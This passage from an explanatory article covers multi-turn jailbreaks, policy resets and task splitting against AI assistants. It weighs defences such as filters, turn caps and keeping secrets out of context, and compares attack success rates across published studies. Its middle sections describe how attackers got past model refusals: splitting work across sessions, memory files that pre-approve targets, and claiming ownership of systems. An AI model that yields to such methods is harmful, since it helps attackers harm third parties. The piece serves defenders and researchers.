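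4. If it finds a match, it sends the customer a standard message instead. It also removes the blocked reply from the stored history, so that the assistant doesn't take its own breach as a precedent.

Even an imperfect filter helps a lot if its errors are independent of the assistant's. Suppose the assistant reveals the code in 5% of attacks and the filter misses one leak in ten. The customer then succeeds in 0.5% of attacks, and the chance of at least one success in ten attacks falls from about 40% to about 5%. In practice, a customer who suspects a filter will ask for the code in a disguised form, and the filter will miss far more than one leak in ten.

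A language model could catch more disguises. The shop would give it the code and ask only whether a reply reveals any of it. The checker can't repeat the code to the customer, because it answers only yes or no and the customer never sees its output. Running a second model adds cost and delay to every reply. Commercial tools that check for breaches of company rules are also appearing. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a monitor that checks for violations of an organisation's policies, including unauthorised disclosure of sensitive data, as well as cyber and biological threats.

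The surest protection is to keep the code out of the assistant's context. When an employee types a code, the assistant can pass it to a small program on the shop's server, which returns only "valid" or "invalid". No amendment, forgery or long conversation can then make the assistant reveal the code, unless an employee has typed it earlier in the same chat. A customer could still guess the code, so it should be long and the program should limit the number of tries.

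The same approach works for many rules about actions. If the assistant may not refund more than a certain amount, the payment system can reject larger refunds whatever the assistant has agreed to. O'Shei recommends pairing a model's own review with such fixed controls, which the model can't bypass. But a payment system can't enforce a rule against giving legal advice or criticising a competitor. For those rules, the shop still depends on the assistant, with a classifier as a second check.

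### Limiting the conversation

Developers can also limit the length of a conversation. In February 2023, shortly after adding a chat mode to its Bing search engine, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. The model had given strange and sometimes hostile replies in long chats, which Microsoft said could confuse it. After five turns, the user had to start a new chat with an empty history. Microsoft raised the cap in steps over the following months.

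A cap on the number of turns works best against dilution, which usually needs a long conversation, although on some models a single later message is enough to override a rule. The cap prevents deletion only if the application also limits the length of messages. It does very little against the other two routes, because an amendment takes about three turns and a forged notice takes one. A low cap also rules out much of what people now use these models for, such as working on a program for hours.

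Another option is to let the model end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps for rare cases of persistent abuse, mainly as a precaution for the model's own welfare. Users could still open a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This is a weak defence against policy resets because a model that has accepted an amendment has no reason to end the chat. An outside program could avoid this problem, for example by closing a chat after the shop's filter has blocked two replies.

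Starting a new conversation undoes all four routes, because the application sends the system prompt with an empty history and the first reply is r₁ = M(q₁ | s). This removes the accepted exception, the forged notice and the hours of talk about shoes, and it restores a deleted rule. It also removes the earlier refusals and anything else that might have made the assistant more likely to refuse.

### Splitting a task across sessions

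Some attackers deliberately start over. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs from people who had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for malicious work. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

One effective method was to split a risky project into parts and give them to the model in different sessions and files. Each request looked harmless by itself, and no session contained enough to show what the parts were for. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a toolkit that divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, so that none had the full objective.

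A policy-reset attack changes the rules within a conversation, whereas splitting divides a harmful project into requests that each follow the rules. A classifier that checks each exchange separately may judge every one correctly and still miss the project, because the harm comes from combining the answers. Capping the number of turns or forcing a restart can even help the attacker by separating the requests.

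A new session does not always begin with a clean history. Some users wrote general permission for their activities into memory files, which the tool reads at the start of each session. Mascellino reports that one fraud operator used such a file to tell the model to treat every target as already approved. This resembles an accepted amendment, except that the software reloads it after every restart. A product that keeps notes between chats therefore has to check what goes into them. Another user approved 121 types of command in advance in a settings file, so the tool could run them without asking. The confirmation step was a limit outside the model, but it ran on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker could change it.

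Logs left behind by careless users are not a random sample, so they can't show how often splitting requests works. Splitting was often unnecessary, since Talos found that many users got what they wanted just by claiming to own the systems they were attacking. In one case the model objected to a user's attack tool, but only after supplying the basic version.

A monitor can detect a task split across sessions only if it links those sessions and assesses them together. The provider can do this within one account, although it will get more false alarms. It can't do this for work that a user moves to another company's model or an uncensored one, as one person in the Talos logs did. A shop whose customers chat without logging in can't reliably tell whether two sessions belong to the same person, so its filter has to assess each conversation separately.

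## How often multi-turn attacks succeed, by model

A success rate depends on the attacker and the test as well as the model. In the MT-JailBench tests by Zhang and colleagues, the XTeaming attack got Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 1 of 159 harmful requests, while the Crescendo attack got it to answer 34. Both attacks had the same limits and judge.

### Retries and chance

A conversation gives an attacker several chances. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. A model could therefore look more than four times as vulnerable in a five-turn test as in a single-turn test, even if the earlier turns did nothing to weaken it.

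Retries alone could produce some of the large published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% for one turn and 86% for five, but five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Conversation may still help the attacker, because a refusal may make the next attempt in the same chat harder, and retries alone would then succeed less than 88% of the time.

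To separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of extra tries, researchers have to give single-message attacks as many tries as multi-turn ones, so *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly equalises the number of calls to the target model. An older comparison, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), ran each prompt only once. The researchers acknowledged that random variation might explain part of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, though probably not all of it.

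The formula also assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed on every request. Suppose instead that attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 5%, and five attempts succeed on about 20% of requests. But fifty attempts succeed on only 50%, while the formula predicts 92%. Zhang and colleagues repeated Crescendo and XTeaming up to 15 times on requests that had not yet succeeded. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few rounds, and some requests never succeeded.

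### Five attacks under the same limits

To measure how much test conditions matter, Zhang and colleagues first ran five multi-turn attacks as their inventors described them, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

The attacks had also used different judges, some of them lenient, so Zhang and colleagues rescored the replies and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the share of 159 harmful requests that each attack got OpenAI's GPT-5 to answer.

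| Attack | Original limits, own judge | Tighter limits, own judge | Original limits, three judges | Tighter limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With the limits in place, Chain of Attack fell from first place to third, and Crescendo rose from last to second. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, so it seems to use its tries efficiently. On the three older models in the same test, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, Crescendo came first under the strictest conditions.

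The choice of judge affected the measured success rate most for Foot-in-the-Door. The judge made for Chain of Attack recorded less than half the success rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that a judge designed for one attack may overcount that attack's successes. Requiring three judges to agree could reject some real successes, so the rates in the last column may be slightly low.

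When Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks, the part that writes the messages affected success more than the rules for revising them or starting again. This result is the closest the study comes to measuring the attacker's skill. The study did not test single-message attacks, so it cannot show how much the extra turns contribute.

### Human attackers in 2024

Skilled people can succeed far more often than automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers from Scale AI attack four defences built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET change the model's internal activity when harmful content comes up, LAT trains the model against disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun to answer.

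| Defence | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The study's headline finding applies to LAT and CYGNET, against which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time and automated attacks less than 10%. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against human attackers.

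Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request. Testers could send any number of messages, while the automated attacks used a single turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The comparison therefore combines the effects of conversation, human skill and extra tries, and the researchers warn against treating it as one-to-one.

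Testers commented that RR responded to harmful content with gibberish, after which they usually had to restart the conversation or go back to an earlier point. They also found it hard to get LAT to comply after a refusal, whereas DERTA could be persuaded. One tester found all of the defended models too restrictive and would have looked for another product.

CYGNET's chat website ends the conversation when it detects harmful content, but its API let the testers continue. Their success rate was 70.4% counting only what they obtained before the website would have ended the conversation, and 77.5% counting what they obtained afterward as well.

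These defences protected a small model from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The study is still a reason to distrust a low attack success rate that comes only from automated single-message tests.

### Cisco's tests of closed models

The broadest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a study for the network and security company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 across all models).

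The last column of the table shows how many independent single-message attempts it would take to match the multi-turn rate. These numbers come from applying the retry formula to Cisco's figures and are not results from the study.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
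| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | Under 1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | Under 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | Under 1 |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded 13.0% to 16.2% of the time against the other four Claude models and about 12% of the time against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4. With 466 attacks, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so most of the differences among these models are too small to rank them.

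GPT-5.4 appears nine times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single-turn ones, an increase that ten independent single-turn tries would also have produced. Conley and Chang do not state how many turns or retries each attack could use, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase comes from repeated attempts alone.

Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. That could not have happened if the multi-turn attacks had started with the single-turn prompts and then continued, so the two tests must have used different material. The gap in success rates therefore partly reflects how hard that material was. Cisco also selected some of its prompts because they had a high success rate, so none of these figures estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

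Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate in the study, but single-message attacks worked on it 34% of the time. Because an attacker can choose either method, Nova 2 Lite was less safe than Claude Opus 4.5, on which the better method succeeded only 11% of the time.

Grok's multi-turn attack success rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reported that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable, while Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* correctly reports a drop. Conley and Chang describe the drop as associated with the setting and do not explain it. It may occur because reasoning gives the model a chance to compare the latest request with the rest of the conversation.

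Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Its tests left out the system prompts and filters that finished products normally have. Chang told Help Net Security that such protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

### What the results say about model design

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 models with Crescendo, XTeaming and a combination of the two, using equal limits and a single judge. Four of those models were in Cisco's study too.

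| Model | Crescendo | XTeaming | Combination | Cisco's multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% | 43.5% |

The two Claude models resisted best in every column, so that part of the ranking is fairly believable. The order of Gemini and Grok depends on the attack. Reasoning did not make Grok safe, given its 81.1% attack success rate, even if reasoning helped in Cisco's test.

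Across the 21 models, whether a model ran with reasoning did not predict how well it resisted attack. The combined attack's success rate ranged from 25% to 89% among the ten models that ran with reasoning on, and the model with the lowest rate overall, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran without reasoning. Only Cisco's two Grok tests compare the same model with and without reasoning, so the evidence that reasoning protects against these attacks comes from a single model.

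Model size has no consistent effect on vulnerability. In Cisco's study, the full GPT-5.4 was about twice as vulnerable as its smaller versions, and the combined attack succeeded 89% of the time against Llama 3 70B and 71% against Llama 3 8B. But the success rate was only 56% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, compared with 89% against the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. A small model may also seem safer than it is if it tries to comply but its answers are too poor for the judge to count.

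The combined attack generally succeeded more often on open-weight models, with a median success rate of 83% on the 12 open-weight models and 64% on the nine closed ones. The ranges overlap widely, from 56% to 99% for open models and from 18% to 86% for closed ones, and the closed models' services may include filters that affected the results. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The highest multi-turn rate was 92.78%, for Mistral Large 2. That is only a few points above the 88.30% for Grok, a closed model, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee resistance.

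Zhang and colleagues also tested three published defences. Two rewrite or correct text, and the third monitors whether the conversation is heading in a dangerous direction. The combined attack succeeded 79% to 84% of the time on Llama 3 70B with a defence and 89% without one. On GPT-4o, the rates were 80% to 86% and 84%, respectively. These general-purpose defences did little against an attacker that could adapt, but the test did not cover filters trained for a narrow subject, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

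None of these comparisons shows which part of a developer's training affects how often attacks succeed. Claude, Gemini and Grok differ in their data, safety training and much else, and the developers do not publish versions that differ in only one of these.

### Developers' tests of newer models

Cisco's models are already a generation or more old. For newer ones, most of the available evidence comes from the companies that made them.

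OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. Astra passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the model would pass a test of one attempt 99% of the time, but a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI tested it without the filters that protect the public product. The attackers were quite different from those used in training, so the improvement does not come only from practice against similar attackers. However, OpenAI chose both the attackers and the scoring.

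A second OpenAI test, with fixed prompts, is less useful for comparing model generations. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score worse. Any set of attacks that worked on an old model will tend to make its successor look better, even if new attacks would work just as well on both.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's multi-turn behaviour was similar to that of Opus 4.8, though its answers on some sensitive subjects were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. In a new multi-turn test on election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product than through the API without them. Cisco's figures, which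 exclude such instructions, may therefore overstate the risk in a finished product.

Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new kinds of attack. Sonnet 5's results were comparable to those of Sonnet 4.6, and it raised concerns earlier in the conversation. Cisco measured a multi-turn attack success rate of 13.4% on Sonnet 4.6, but that doesn't imply a similar rate for Sonnet 5, because the two companies used different attacks and definitions of failure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't be compared directly for the same reason.

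### Rates for policy resets alone

None of the multi-turn rates above isolates policy-reset attacks. Conley and Chang group their attacks into role-play, ambiguous context, reframing of refusals, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Average success rates ranged from 20.0% for escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Cisco has no separate category for proposals to amend the rules. The category closest to an attack on the rules, instruction manipulation, succeeded 23.7% of the time, but that figure is for single-turn prompts.

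Scale's rates also combine several tactics, though a few of the attacks may have involved forgery. One tester wrote that "dialogue injection", which probably means typing a fake conversation into a message, had worked well on DERTA. The tester assumed that the organisers had stopped allowing it for this reason.

OpenAI's Astra report has the closest figure to a success rate for policy-reset attacks alone. In tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. At that rate, a customer who made 100 independent attempts to get the shop assistant to break its rule would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

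That estimate is probably too optimistic. The test attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. People who adapt to what they see may find weaknesses that GPT-Red does not. The figure also doesn't separate amendments from forged notices or show whether resistance changes over a long conversation. Microsoft tested amendments separately in Skeleton Key but didn't report a success rate.

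Cisco's prompt extraction category is closer to what the shop wants to prevent, since the shop's code is in the system prompt. Multi-turn attacks in this category succeeded in 31 of 75 cases (41%). But this is an average over 15 very different models, with only five attacks on each, and Cisco did not test products with an operator's system prompt. To learn its own risk, a shop would have to attack its own assistant, with a dummy code in place of the real one and a fixed limit on turns and retries.
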